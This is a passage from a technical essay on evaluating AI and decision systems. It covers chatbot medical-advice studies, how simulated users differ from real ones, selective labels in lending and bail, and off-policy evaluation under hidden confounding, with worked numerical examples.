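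The design doesn't fully separate the user's failures from the model's. A participant may omit a symptom because the model never asked about it, and in some conversations the model misunderstood what the participant had written. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A buyer who relied on the complete cases would have overestimated the benefit of every model. Participants who used a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. Differences between the models on the complete cases also did not clearly carry over to conversation. GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of the complete cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group. For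 naming conditions, Command R+ came last on the complete cases and first in conversation, though that lead is small enough to be chance.

These models are now old, and the participants were only pretending to be ill. Newer systems may ask better questions, as the Microsoft results suggest. But better diagnosis would address only the first drop. People may still fail to act on a system's conclusions unless it also presents them more clearly.

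### How simulated users differ from people

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models in place of the participants. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with under 34.5% and under 44.2% for the human participants. One likely reason is that a simulated patient has a language model's medical knowledge, which helps it describe symptoms and judge the advice.

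The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, the researchers plotted human accuracy on the ten scenarios against simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, and three models are too few to estimate how often simulated patients would rank two systems wrongly.

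*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users on tasks for AI agents. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. This error can change a ranking if one candidate is stronger on hard tasks and the other on moderate ones. The simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions than human users. They represented speakers of African American Vernacular English especially poorly, and the discrepancies grew with age, so a ranking based on simulated users could be less reliable for some groups than for others.

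*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that in ordinary chatbot conversations, simulated users wrote longer, more readable messages with fewer grammatical errors and were easier to satisfy than real users. Real users mostly looked for information or asked the chatbot to write something, while simulated users often asked for analysis or guidance on methods. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was generally closer to real behaviour, so an organisation that has its own logs has a good reason to build a simulated user from them. Still, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons between simulated and real users are scarce, so there is little basis for assuming that a particular simulator is accurate.

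A simulated user has only the facts that its designer provided, even if it writes exactly like a customer. If the designer didn't think of the airline's special rule for bereavement, a chatbot that asks why the customer wants to cancel gains nothing and may lose points for an unnecessary question. A simulated user that invents a plausible answer, as the Gatekeeper does, avoids the penalty but can't supply the rule. It helps to read the requests that the simulated user declined. If several candidates asked for the same unlisted fact, that suggests the test lacks something important.

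The opposite error is to reward questions that real people can't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, contrasts two questions. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives little guidance. A question about the internal state of a cache manager might be very useful, but the typical user wouldn't know the answer. A simulated user with the full specification would answer the cache question immediately.

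Checking one such assumption can be fairly easy. The airline could ask 100 recent customers which type of ticket they hold and compare their replies with the bookings. If a wrong "yes" does no extra harm and each question carries a penalty of 0.02, D needs correct replies from more than 62% of customers to beat A. If 80 of the 100 answer correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so D should still beat A for this mix of tickets. If only 55 do, the interval is about 45% to 65%, so either system could be better, and the airline could try a question that is easier to answer, such as what the ticket cost. The airline should also count customers who confidently name the wrong type, because D would then give them a wrong answer, which can do more harm than giving no answer.

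## When outcomes are recorded only for chosen cases

The airline can ask its customers about their tickets, but a bank that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Its records contain outcomes only for the people it accepted. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers.

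When labels are selective, an offline test can assess a stricter system fairly easily, but not a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlender that wanted to test a program on its loan officers' old decisions. The repayment data showed which decision was right when the program would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but there was no repayment data when the program would have approved a loan that an officer refused.

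### Why accepted applicants are a poor guide to refused ones

The obvious way to estimate the missing outcomes is to assume that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same file. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files, and half of them impress a loan officer in conversation. Of the 500 who impress, 5% would default, and officers accept 90%. Of the other 500, 25% would default, and officers accept 30%.

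The bank then accepts 600 of the 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those (10%) default. Of the 400 it refuses, 90 (22.5%) would have defaulted. The files are identical, but 75% of the accepted applicants had impressed an officer, compared with 12.5% of the refused ones. In the earlier notation, the context mix P(u|x) differs between accepted and refused cases because the officers used u to decide.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates how a model would perform on people without recorded outcomes by assuming that past selection depended only on recorded features. The assumption is reasonable if a program made the past decisions from those features alone. In this example, where human officers made the decisions, the method would estimate a 10% default rate for refused applicants, less than half the true rate.

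### The breakdown point of a comparison

In practice, the bank knows only that it accepted 600 of these applicants, that 60 of them defaulted, and that it refused the other 400. Suppose it is comparing two lending rules. Rule A would accept all 1,000, rule B would refuse them all, and the rules agree on everyone else. The default rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 6% (60/1,000), if none of the 400 would have defaulted, to 46% (460/1,000), if all of them would have. Deriving such a range when the data don't determine a single value is called partial identification.

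Suppose also that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so lending is profitable when fewer than 20% of borrowers default. In the table, the profit on one repaid loan is 1.

| Assumed default rate of the 400 refused | Default rate of all 1,000 | Profit from A minus profit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | +700 |
| 10% (same as the accepted) | 10% | +500 |
| 22.5% (as in the example above) | 15% | +250 |
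| 35% | 20% | 0 |
| 100% | 46% | −1,300 |

A is better as long as fewer than 35% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, so 35% is the breakdown point of this conclusion. Since 10% of the accepted applicants defaulted, the conclusion fails only if hidden context makes the refused applicants at least 3.5 times as risky as accepted applicants with the same file.

Asking how good the officers must have been at spotting defaulters may make it easier to judge whether that is plausible. At the breakdown point, 200 of the 1,000 applicants would default, and 140 of those 200 were refused. The officers would have had to turn away 70% of the future defaulters but only about a third of the people who would repay (260 of 800), based entirely on information missing from the file. A bank may find this hard to believe if its officers spend five minutes on each application, but it is more plausible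 if they visit each applicant's business.

The breakdown point is also an estimate. With 600 accepted cases, the 95% interval for their default rate is about 7.6% to 12.4%, so the breakdown point could be anywhere from about 31% to 39%. More data would narrow this interval but not the range from 6% to 46%.

### From one kind of applicant to a whole system

Real applicants have many different files, and evaluators may want to know a system's accuracy as well as its profit. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a general method. Let D = 1 if the bank made the loan and 0 if it did not, and let Y* = 1 if the applicant would default on a loan, whether or not they got one. The evaluator sets limits on

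δ(x) = P(Y*=1 | D=0, x) − P(Y*=1 | D=1, x),

which is how much riskier the refused applicants are than accepted applicants with the same file. The default rate for everyone with file x is then

P(Y*=1 | x) = P(Y*=1 | D=1, x) + P(D=0 | x) · δ(x).

In the example, the default rate of the accepted is 0.10 and the share refused is 0.4. With no assumptions, δ can be anything from −0.10 to 0.90, which again gives a range of 6% to 46%. Assuming the file contains everything relevant sets δ to 0. The useful assumptions lie between these two, such as assuming that the refused default at most twice as often as the accepted.

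Many scores can be written as the average of β₀(x) + β₁(x) · Y*, where β₀ and β₁ depend on the system's output. To find the highest possible score, the evaluator uses the upper limit on δ for files where β₁ is positive and the lower limit where it is negative. Swapping the limits gives the lowest possible score.

For the profit from lending, β₀ is 1 and β₁ is −5 for applicants the rule accepts, and both are 0 for those it refuses. For the squared error of a predicted risk s, β₀ is s² and β₁ is 1 − 2s. Extra defaults among the refused therefore increase the error where the system predicted a risk below 50% and reduce it where the predicted risk was above 50%. Some measures, such as the share of defaulters a system identifies, need more work because the unknown outcomes also affect the total number of defaulters.

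Other methods limit how strongly hidden facts influenced the old decision, which is a limit on propensities. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the difference in outcomes, because it is hard to reason about what swayed a past judge or doctor. They show that several of the other methods also imply limits on this difference.

### Using a related outcome

The range shrinks if the bank has a proxy outcome, a related result that it can observe for everyone. Suppose it can check whether each applicant later defaulted on a credit card. Among accepted applicants, the card and loan outcomes differ in 8% of cases. Among refused applicants, 15% defaulted on a card. If the two outcomes would also differ in 8% of refused cases, between 7% and 23% of refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan. Even 23% is below the breakdown point of 35%, so A is better.

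This assumes that the card record is as reliable for refused applicants as for accepted ones, which the bank can't test. The conclusion has some margin, because the card record would have to be wrong for more than 20% of refused applicants before A could lose. But a refusal might make the record less reliable, for example if people who can't get a loan borrow on their cards instead.

A proxy can also differ systematically from the outcome that matters, as Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ground(less) Truth*. Medical spending is a well-known example. Black patients in the US have often had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so a system trained to predict cost can favour healthier white patients over sicker Black ones. An evaluator who used spending to fill in missing health outcomes would tend to approve of that system.

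When no proxy exists for a missing outcome, experts can estimate it. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover, and then nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions against the outcome where it is certain, and against experts' guesses about what would have happened where it isn't. Keeping the two scores separate is sensible because agreement with a guess is weaker evidence than agreement with an outcome.

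### Decision-makers assigned at random

Banks and courts often have several people making the same kind of decision, some more lenient than others. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, explain that this helps because one person might have accepted a case that another refused. Suppose the 1,000 applicants had been divided at random between two officers.

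| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted | 400 | 200 |
| Defaulted | 44 | 16 |
| Lowest possible default rate for all 500 | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Highest possible default rate for all 500 | 28.8% | 63.2% |

Because the assignment was random, the two groups would have the same default rate on average if everyone got a loan. That rate must lie within both groups' ranges, so it is between 8.8% and 28.8%, a narrower range than the 6% to 46% from the pooled records. A is now better unless at least 56% of the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused would have defaulted. If an officer had accepted 460 of the 500 and 55 had defaulted, the range would have been 11% to 19%, which would have shown that A is better.

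With more officers, the lower limit comes from whoever recorded the largest share of defaults, and the upper limit from whoever recorded the largest share of repayments. These may be different people, since a permissive officer may reveal the most defaults while a precise one reveals the most repayments. D'Amour points out that combining them gives a tighter range than relying on the most lenient decision-maker alone, the approach *The Selective Labels Problem* had proposed. But if each officer handled only a few cases, the most extreme results will partly reflect luck.

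Under a stronger assumption, the officers' records can give an exact answer. The lenient officer's acceptance rate was 40 percentage points higher than the strict officer's. Borrowers who were accepted and then defaulted made up 8.8% of all applicants under the lenient officer and 3.2% under the strict one, a difference of 5.6 points. Dividing 5.6 by 40 gives a default rate of 14% for the whole group.

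The calculation is right only if the applicants whose acceptance depends most on which officer they see are as risky as the rest. Here it implies that 26% of the people the lenient officer refused would have defaulted, compared with 11% of those the officer accepted. That is plausible, but the data don't confirm it. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong" and derive ranges for the answer when those assumptions fail.

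Having several decision-makers doesn't provide outcomes for cases that all of them refuse. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) suggest treating the experts' decision as the correct answer where they appear to agree. They tried this with a child-abuse hotline, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias, and that the recorded data alone can't rule this out. The approach is particularly risky for choosing between systems, because it counts a system as wrong whenever the system disagrees with the experts' consensus, which it may have been built to improve on.

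### A study of an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of them led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applications had no recorded outcome, either because the bank refused them or because the applicant turned down the bank's terms, perhaps after a better offer elsewhere. The hidden context therefore includes the applicants' reasons as well as the bank's.

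The researchers trained a risk score on the funded loans. They then assumed that people without a loan would have defaulted at least as often as borrowers with the same recorded details, and at most Γ times as often. If Γ is 1, the score's error is 0.143. If Γ is 2, the error lies between 0.138 and 0.182, which is still a fairly narrow range. (The paper calls this measure mean squared error. But predicting no defaults at all would give a mean squared error of only about 0.02, so the figures are probably its square root.)

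With Γ at 1, the error also differed by income, at 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The two groups' ranges don't overlap until Γ reaches 1.69, so that is the breakdown point for the claim that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants.

The claim is more robust than it looks from this number alone. The ranges meet at 1.69 only if unfunded applicants with higher incomes are 1.69 times as risky as funded ones, while unfunded applicants with lower incomes are hardly riskier at all. If hidden context raised the risk by the same factor in both groups, most of the difference should remain.

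The gap in squared error may mean only that poorer applicants default more often, not that the score serves them worse. When defaults are rare, squared error depends mostly on how common they are. The researchers also calculated the probability that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. This was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group, a small difference in the opposite direction, and the ranges already overlap at a Γ of 1.25.

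The weakest assumption is probably that people without a loan were never safer than similar people with one. Those who turned the bank down because a competitor offered a lower rate may well have been safer. A bank that recorded the applicants it refused separately from those who declined its offer could set different limits for each group.

Allowing for hidden context also changed which applicants looked safest. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, replacing the ordinary risk score with one that assumes the worst case for a Γ of 2 would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

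### An algorithm that wins whatever the missing outcomes are

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows how an organisation can check whether any available algorithm would be better than its current one. The method doesn't assume a limit on how much refused cases differ from accepted ones. It fills in every missing outcome so that the current algorithm's decision is correct. In lending, an applicant whose outcome is missing is assumed to repay if the current algorithm would accept them and to default if it would refuse them. The method then searches for an algorithm that still makes fewer mistakes than the current one.

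The method assumes that the current algorithm is right in every case where it disagrees with a challenger and the outcome is missing. A challenger that is still better under this assumption is better under every other pattern of missing outcomes too. Any other pattern can only help the challenger where the two algorithms disagree, and missing outcomes can't affect the comparison where they agree, because both are then right or both are wrong.

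Suppose B is the bank's current rule. In the worst case for A, all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. A then makes 460 mistakes by lending to defaulters, while B makes 540 by refusing people who repaid. Since A makes fewer mistakes even in this case, it makes fewer in every case.

Liu and colleagues require the new algorithm to improve accuracy in each of two groups, such as two races, without widening the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. The missing outcomes don't affect that difference, which depends only on the decisions. If the search succeeds, it yields a single algorithm with the largest improvement that can be guaranteed for both groups. If it fails, there is some pattern of missing outcomes under which no algorithm meets both requirements, although that pattern may be far-fetched.

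This has a practical use in US employment law. A selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. If there were no way to handle missing outcomes, an employer could argue that the two procedures can't be compared.

The guarantee covers only the number of mistakes, with both kinds counted equally. For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the same pattern of missing outcomes leaves A 1,300 units behind B. The method also needs recorded defaults and repayments for every kind of applicant, so it can't handle kinds the bank always refused. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its applications to real data are still to come.

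### Are worst-case ranges too wide to be useful?

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that evaluators often make the range for the difference between two systems wider than necessary by working out a range for each system and then subtracting one from the other. Ranges based on few assumptions are commonly criticised as too wide to decide anything, and the paper agrees that without further assumptions such ranges "tend to be uninformative".

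Suppose the bank has 10,000 past applicants, of whom it refused 3,000, and that A and B disagree only on the 1,000 discussed above. Each rule's share of correct decisions is uncertain by 30 percentage points, because nobody knows the outcomes of the 3,000. Subtracting one range from the other gives a difference that is uncertain by 60 points. But A and B make the same decision on 2,600 of the 3,000, so those outcomes cancel. With only the other 400 outcomes uncertain, A is ahead by between 0.8 and 8.8 points, a range that is 8 points wide and excludes zero.

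Guerdan and colleagues tried this on about 48,000 synthetic patient records modelled on real ones from a US care programme for high-risk patients. They compared the existing practice, in which doctors used a risk score to help decide whom to enrol, with enrolling patients by the score alone. They measured the share of patients left out of the programme who really were low-risk. They also assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts could have influenced the doctors.

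Subtracting separate ranges showed a clear difference only for patients aged 65 and over. Cancelling the shared uncertainty showed that the score alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65. The researchers don't regard this as a verdict on the real programme, since the data were synthetic. Cancelling gives no improvement for the share of enrolled patients who were high-risk, because the uncertainty that cancels comes from patients whom neither policy enrols.

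A bail study shows that ranges can be informative even without such limits. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave judges a computed risk assessment in randomly selected cases. Judges either released each person without payment or required cash bail. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released without payment someone who then behaved badly.

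Random assignment made it possible to compare judges with and without the assessment exactly, even though many outcomes were missing. Suppose people who were released without payment and then missed court made up 12% of cases without the assessment and 10% with it. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would miss court if released. The judges with the assessment must therefore have required cash from more of these people, by 2 percentage points of all cases, although nobody can tell which people they were. In the actual trial, the assessment didn't change the judges' error rate.

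The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers could derive only a range for how well it would have performed. The range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. Replacing the judges with a large language model also gave worse results.

One reason is that few of the missing outcomes mattered. Among cases decided without the assessment, the judge required cash and the algorithm recommended release in only 9.4%. In 20.7%, the algorithm recommended cash but the judge released the person, so the outcome was recorded. It would have been far harder to evaluate an algorithm that recommended release much more often than the judges did.

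When the range includes zero, one option is to choose the system with the best worst case. This can matter in practice, as in a biomarker example in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), where the preferred treatment rule changed once the analysis allowed for hidden confounding. But the worst case can be too pessimistic. Under this rule, the bank would choose B because A could lose 1,300 units, even though that would happen only if every refused applicant would have defaulted. With the breakdown point, the bank can make a more realistic judgement about whether its officers could have picked out 70% of the future defaulters among people whose files looked the same.

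## Estimating a new system's value from logs of an old one

Many organisations observe the outcome of each action they take, but not what would have happened had they acted differently. A news site knows whether a reader clicked on the top article, but not whether the same reader would have clicked on a different one. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new system would perform, using records of decisions that another system made. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) gives the example of a doctor who assesses a new treatment using records of patients who received the standard one, because a trial might be unethical.

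If a program chose the logged actions at random, with known probabilities that depended only on recorded facts, the unrecorded context averages out, as in a randomised trial. But the estimate can favour the worse system if people chose the actions, or if a program followed rules that used unrecorded facts.

### Weighting the recorded outcomes

The propensity of an action is the probability with which the earlier decision-maker took it in a given case. Inverse propensity weighting uses the cases in which the new system f would have taken the recorded action, and gives more weight to actions that were unlikely:

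V(f) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = a_i] · r_i / p_i.

Here n is the number of cases, a_i is the action recorded in case i, r_i is its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and p_i is its propensity. The term in square brackets is 1 if f would have taken action a_i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the airline receives many messages that say only "My refund hasn't arrived" and answers each one with either emailed instructions or a phone call. Half of the problems are simple and half are complicated, but the log doesn't record which. Emails solve 70% of the simple problems and 30% of the complicated ones. Calls solve 80% of the simple problems and 40% of the complicated ones. Emailing everyone would therefore solve 50% of all problems, and calling everyone would solve 60%.

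If a program emails a random 20% of these customers and calls the rest, 1,000 cases will include about 200 emails, half of them for simple problems. About 100 of the emails succeed. Each success counts five times because the propensity was 0.2, so the estimate for emailing everyone is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The 800 calls produce 480 successes, each counted 1.25 times because the propensity was 0.8, so the estimate for calling everyone is 60%. Both estimates are right, although neither the program nor the evaluator knew which problems were simple.

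The same log can be used to assess any number of candidate systems. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service built on this idea and cites a calculation that a billion decision rules could be tested with the data needed for 21 A/B tests. But the estimates apply only to the population in the log. On the news site MSN, a rule trained on one day's data earned 73% as many clicks the next day as a freshly trained rule, and 46% as many the day after that.

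Weighting can't assess an action that the old system never took, and its estimates for rare actions are noisy. If the airline's program had emailed only 2% of customers, the estimate for emailing everyone would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even with 10,000 logged cases. Taufiq notes that the weights become more extreme as the old and new systems diverge. Capping them reduces the noise but introduces bias.

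The doubly robust estimator reduces the noise by adding a model m(x, a), which predicts the success rate of action a from the observed context:

V(f) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i { m(x_i, f(x_i)) + 1[f(x_i) = a_i] · (r_i − m(x_i, a_i)) / p_i }.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction for the action f would take, then uses the weighted cases only to correct the model's errors. Even a model that predicts 50% for every case would reduce the margin in the example from 10 points to about 7. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the propensities are right, which is where the name comes from. This protects against mistakes in using the recorded facts, but not against an unrecorded fact that influenced both the action and the outcome.

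### When staff know more than the log contains

Now suppose the airline's agents look into each problem before choosing whether to email or call. They email 80% of customers with simple problems and 20% of those with complicated ones. The table below gives the outcomes for 1,000 cases, but the log contains only the last column.

| Action | Simple problems solved | Complicated problems solved | All problems solved |
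|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 280 of 400 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |
| Call | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

In the log, emails look 14 points better than calls, but they are 10 points worse for both kinds of problem. They look better because the agents sent emails mostly to customers with easy problems.

Weighting doesn't help if the evaluator has to estimate the propensities from the log. The agents emailed half of the customers, so the estimated propensity is 0.5 for both actions. Each success then gets a weight of 2, and the estimates are again 62% and 48%. The true propensities would remove the error, giving 280/0.8 + 30/0.2 = 500 successes per 1,000 customers for emails and 80/0.2 + 160/0.8 = 600 for calls.

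In general, for cases with the same x, the weighted estimate for action a approaches

Σ_u P(u|x) · [p(a|x,u) / p̂(a|x)] · s(x, u, a),

where s is the action's success rate in the full context, p(a|x,u) is the true propensity and p̂(a|x) is the one the evaluator used. If a program chose at random using only x, and the evaluator knows its probabilities, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the formula gives the average success rate across the context mix. With the agents, the ratio for emails is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for simple problems and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for complicated ones. The estimate therefore gives simple problems four times as much weight as complicated ones, even though they are equally common.

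The doubly robust estimator makes the same error. A model fitted to the log predicts 62% for emails. The emailed cases match this prediction on average, so with propensities of 0.5 the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 62%. With the true propensities, the correction is −12 points and the estimate is 50%.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, give a real example from medicine. Among 700 patients with kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But open surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because three-quarters of its patients had large stones, which were harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of the other patients. Since the records included stone size,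 researchers could average each treatment's success rates over the same mix of stones, which gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for the other procedure. The airline can't do this because its log doesn't include the type of problem.

### How much hidden influence would change the answer

An evaluator who doesn't know the true propensities can still ask how far they would have to be from the estimated ones to change the conclusion. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that the true odds of an action differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Λ:

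1/Λ ≤ [p(a|x,u) / (1 − p(a|x,u))] ÷ [p̂(a|x) / (1 − p̂(a|x))] ≤ Λ.

A Λ of 1 means that hidden context had no influence on the choice. In the airline's case, the estimated odds of an email are 1 to 1. The true odds are 4 to 1 for simple problems and 1 to 4 for complicated ones, so the true Λ is 4. (Unlike Γ in the Australian bank study, Λ limits the influence on the decision, not the difference in outcomes.)

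For each Λ, the evaluator can calculate the range of success rates that fit the log.

| Λ | Email everyone | Call everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 48% |
| 1.2 | 58–65% | 44–52% |
| 1.37 | 55–67% | 42–55% |
| 4 | 39–76% | 30–68% |

The ranges first meet at a Λ of about 1.37, which is the breakdown point of the conclusion that emails are better. At that value, the agents' true chance of sending an email could be anywhere between 42% and 58%. So if what the agents knew shifted their choices by as little as 8 percentage points, emails might be no better than calls. With the true Λ of 4, the ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the log whether emails or calls are better.

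More records wouldn't help, because very different situations can produce the same log. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two "worlds" that produce identical data but have different best actions. All three situations in the next table would produce the airline's 62% and 48%. In the last two, each hidden context occurs in half of the cases.

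| Situation | Chance that agents email | Success of emails and calls | Email everyone | Call everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden influence | 50% in every case | 62% and 48% | 62% | 48% |
| Weak influence (Λ = 1.37) | 58% in one context, 42% in the other | Both 100% in one context, both 10% in the other | 55% | 55% |
| The actual case (Λ = 4) | 80% for simple problems, 20% for complicated ones | 70% and 80% for simple problems, 30% and 40% for complicated ones | 50% | 60% |

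Such a small Λ is enough because, in the situation with weak influence, the hidden fact has a huge effect on success. The agents need to act on it only slightly to produce a 14-point gap between two equally good actions. The model limits how much the hidden fact can influence the choice of action, but not how much it can influence the outcome. An evaluator who can rule out such extreme effects on success could justify narrower ranges.

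### Sharper estimators

A range is sharp if no narrower one is valid under the same assumptions. One simple method lets each case's weight vary freely within its limits, then divides by the total weight. Its ranges aren't sharp. In the airline's data, agents emailed half of the customers, so the correct weights for emails must average exactly 2, but the method doesn't enforce this. Its two ranges would already meet at a Λ of 1.33.

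Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a direct formula for sharp limits. For an action with estimated propensity p, the upper limit on the average outcome among cases with the same x is

[p + (1 − p)/Λ] · L + [p + (1 − p) · Λ] · H.

To find H and L, the evaluator sorts the outcomes recorded for that action and separates the best fraction, 1/(1 + Λ), from the rest. H is what the best outcomes contribute to the overall average, and L is what the others contribute. For the lower limit, the larger weight goes to the worst outcomes instead.

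If Λ is 2 and p is 0.5, the best third of outcomes gets a weight of 1.5 and the rest get 0.75. Calls succeeded in 48% of the recorded cases, so the best third are all successes. They account for 33.3 of the 48 percentage points, and the remaining successes account for 14.7. The upper limit on the success rate for calls is therefore 1.5 × 33.3 + 0.75 × 14.7, or about 61%.

With more complex data, the evaluator must estimate p and the distribution of outcomes, and errors in these estimates affect the limits. Hess and colleagues add a correction that removes the main part of this effect and, with large samples, gives the lowest possible variance. An earlier method by Kallus and Zhou searched for the worst-case weights numerically. It used one cut-off for the whole dataset, so a small error in a few propensities could change the weights of every case.

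Hess and colleagues used simulated data to test how much each method's learned decision rule improved outcomes over choosing at random. When the true Λ was 8, the improvement was 0.07 units for an ordinary doubly robust method, 0.22 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.66 for the new one. When the true Λ was 2, the ordinary method did better than the new one (1.30 against 1.12), so guarding against hidden context can lead to a worse rule when the confounding is mild. In both tests, the researchers gave Kallus and Zhou's method and the new one the correct Λ, which nobody would know in practice. In another test, where the true Λ was 7, the new method still beat the ordinary one with its Λ set as high as 100.

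They also used a randomised trial of four treatments for stroke. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. The new method learned the best treatment rule at Λ = 24. But if the four groups were equally large and half of the patients had above-average blood pressure, the deletions changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of only about 2. The Λ that produces the best rule therefore doesn't measure the amount of confounding.

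An evaluator comparing two systems should apply these limits only to cases where the systems would act differently, as with the two lending rules.

### Justifying a value of Λ

The evaluator can't determine Λ from the log, because every value from 1 upwards fits the same data. The evaluator can report the breakdown point instead of choosing a value, but someone still has to judge whether a hidden influence of that size is plausible.

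Evaluators often judge how large Λ might be by measuring how much the recorded variables influenced the decision. They leave out one variable at a time, estimate the propensities again and note how much the odds change. Suppose the airline had recorded whether each customer wrote in the evening, and agents emailed 60% of evening writers and 40% of the others. Leaving that variable out would change the odds by a factor of 1.5. If the type of problem influenced the agents at least as much as the time of day, Λ would be at least 1.5, above the breakdown point of 1.37.

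*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) applies this method to patient survival and uses the largest change in the odds as each variable's benchmark. In one dataset with 47 recorded variables, only nine, including income, race, sex and age, had a benchmark below the critical value of the sensitivity parameter. A hidden factor as influential as any of the other 38 could therefore have changed the conclusion.

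*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that such benchmarks put no bound on the real hidden factor unless one makes the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded ones. That assumption is doubtful when people make the decisions, since an agent may look at the booking precisely because the message doesn't contain what matters most. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) finds benchmarks most useful when researchers already have a good idea of what drives the decisions. The airline could learn more about this by asking its agents how they choose, or by looking up the type of problem for a sample of old cases.

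Past randomisation can also help in choosing Λ. In a study of the US job-training programme JTPA, eligibility for training was random, but people decided for themselves whether to take part. The random eligibility gives a range for the effect of training that doesn't depend on people's reasons for taking part. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) picks the smallest Λ that gives a lower limit no higher than the lower end of this range. This bases Λ on evidence, but few logs include this kind of randomisation.

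Other methods try to estimate the value instead of a range. They need either proxies for the hidden factor or an instrument, which is something that influenced the decision but affected the outcome in no other way. If a shortage of telephone staff led the airline to send more emails on certain days, regardless of the problem, that shortage could serve as an instrument. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine instruments and proxies from several datasets, none of which would be enough alone, to estimate how a decision rule would do in a new setting. They prove that this works under certain assumptions about what causes what, and support it with numerical experiments. Those assumptions are hard to defend in practice. If the airline was short of telephone staff because a storm had cancelled many flights, the refund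 problems on those days were probably different too.

### Confounding in recommender logs

Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that ordinary engineering practices cause confounding even in logs from recommender systems, because teams ignore facts that an earlier program used. These logs should be the easiest case, since the company in principle holds all the data that influenced the program's choices.

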